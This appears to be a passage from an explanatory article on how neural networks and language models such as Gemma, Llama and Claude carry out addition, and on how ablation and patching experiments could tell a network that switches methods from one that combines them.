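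*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes that there are two algorithms. It presents both as approximate uses of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. 59 is prime, so it can't be split into equal steps in this way, but neurons can respond to numbers that are roughly evenly spaced. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons responds to numbers about four apart. Other groups have other spacings, and together the groups identify the answer. Neurons in a Clock network behave similarly.

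Both descriptions can be correct. The networks differ in whether they multiply or average, but both combine several repeating patterns. Similarly, counting-all and the min strategy are different procedures, but both are ways of counting. Whether a child or network has switched methods depends partly on how finely researchers distinguish one method from another.

### One model on related kinds of sum

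A language model might contain several methods even if each small network mostly learns one. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, uses substantially different computations for closely related kinds of two-number arithmetic, although one method would work for all of them. A child may similarly use one strategy for 9+1 and another for 5+5, but the child's switch usually saves time or avoids mistakes. The paper treats the model's inconsistency as a weakness and suggests that models fail partly because they can't switch smoothly between methods.

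Some of the difference may come from how numbers are split up in the input. Gemma 2 models split a number into digits, so a longer sum takes up more positions in the text and needs a longer answer. Different components could matter on longer sums even if the model adds each pair of digits in the same way.

Later evidence from Llama points towards one shared method. Naganna and colleagues found that many of the same neurons are important for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code. The formats may differ more in how the numbers reach those neurons. They cite an earlier finding that a small set of attention connections is enough to carry the numbers to the last position in a bare sum, but not in a word problem or a line of code.

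Feucht and colleagues gave Llama questions about months, for which a second method would have been useful, but the model reused its 28 addition neurons. At the position where Llama produces its answer, the researchers could not reliably find a circular representation of the months until layers 22–25, well after layer 18 had computed the sum. Llama was also surprisingly bad at explicit modular arithmetic with cycles of 7, 12 and 24. It therefore probably had no working clock procedure to switch to.

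### How to tell switching from adding up

To detect switching, researchers would have to record each component's effect on each problem separately. The next table uses invented numbers for a network with two groups of neurons, A and B. It shows how far the logit of the right answer falls when a researcher turns off one group.

| Problem | Network that switches: A off | Network that switches: B off | Network that combines: A off | Network that combines: B off |
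|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2+3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4+1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 36+59 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 27+48 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The averages are the same, so a study that reported only averages would miss the difference, just as average solution times hid children's strategies. In the network that switches, the problems fall into two clusters, each depending on a different group of neurons.

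Clusters of neurons alone would not show that a network holds whole procedures, because heuristic neurons also matter for some problems and not others. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180, for example, matters for 100+60 but not for 36+59. The researcher would also have to show that each group can produce the right answers to its own problems without the other. The best-known groups in Llama fail this test, because Feucht and colleagues' neurons cluster by period and each cluster supplies only part of the answer to a sum.

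It also matters how the groups interact. If $z_t^A$ and $z_t^B$ are the two groups' contributions to the logit of answer $t$, a network that combines them computes

$$z_t = z_t^A + z_t^B$$

while a network that switches computes something closer to

$$z_t = g\,z_t^A + (1-g)\,z_t^B$$

where $g$ is near 1 on some problems and near 0 on others. In this case the groups compete, because more influence for one means less for the other.

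A researcher could test whether a network switches between the groups or combines them by making the groups disagree. Suppose patching makes group A add 3 to the logit of 94, 2 to that of 95 and 0 to that of 96, while group B adds 0, 2 and 3 to the same logits. A network that switches will answer 94 or 96, depending on which group it uses. A network that combines them will answer 95, because the total for 95 is 4 and the totals for 94 and 96 are 3, even though each group adds more to another answer.

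Ameisen and colleagues' experiments on Claude come close to this test. When they disturbed the path for the last digit of 36+59, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, so the tens digit was still right. A model using only one path would probably not give this answer. The result suggests that Claude combines the paths, but it covers only one sum and two paths that each supply part of the answer.

Another test is to look for a backup procedure, like the counting a child falls back on. If a network had a complete second procedure, it might still add correctly after researchers disabled the first. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons whose heuristics fitted a prompt, the network got most of the answers wrong. This is evidence against two fully separate procedures, but two procedures that shared some of the disabled neurons would have failed together.
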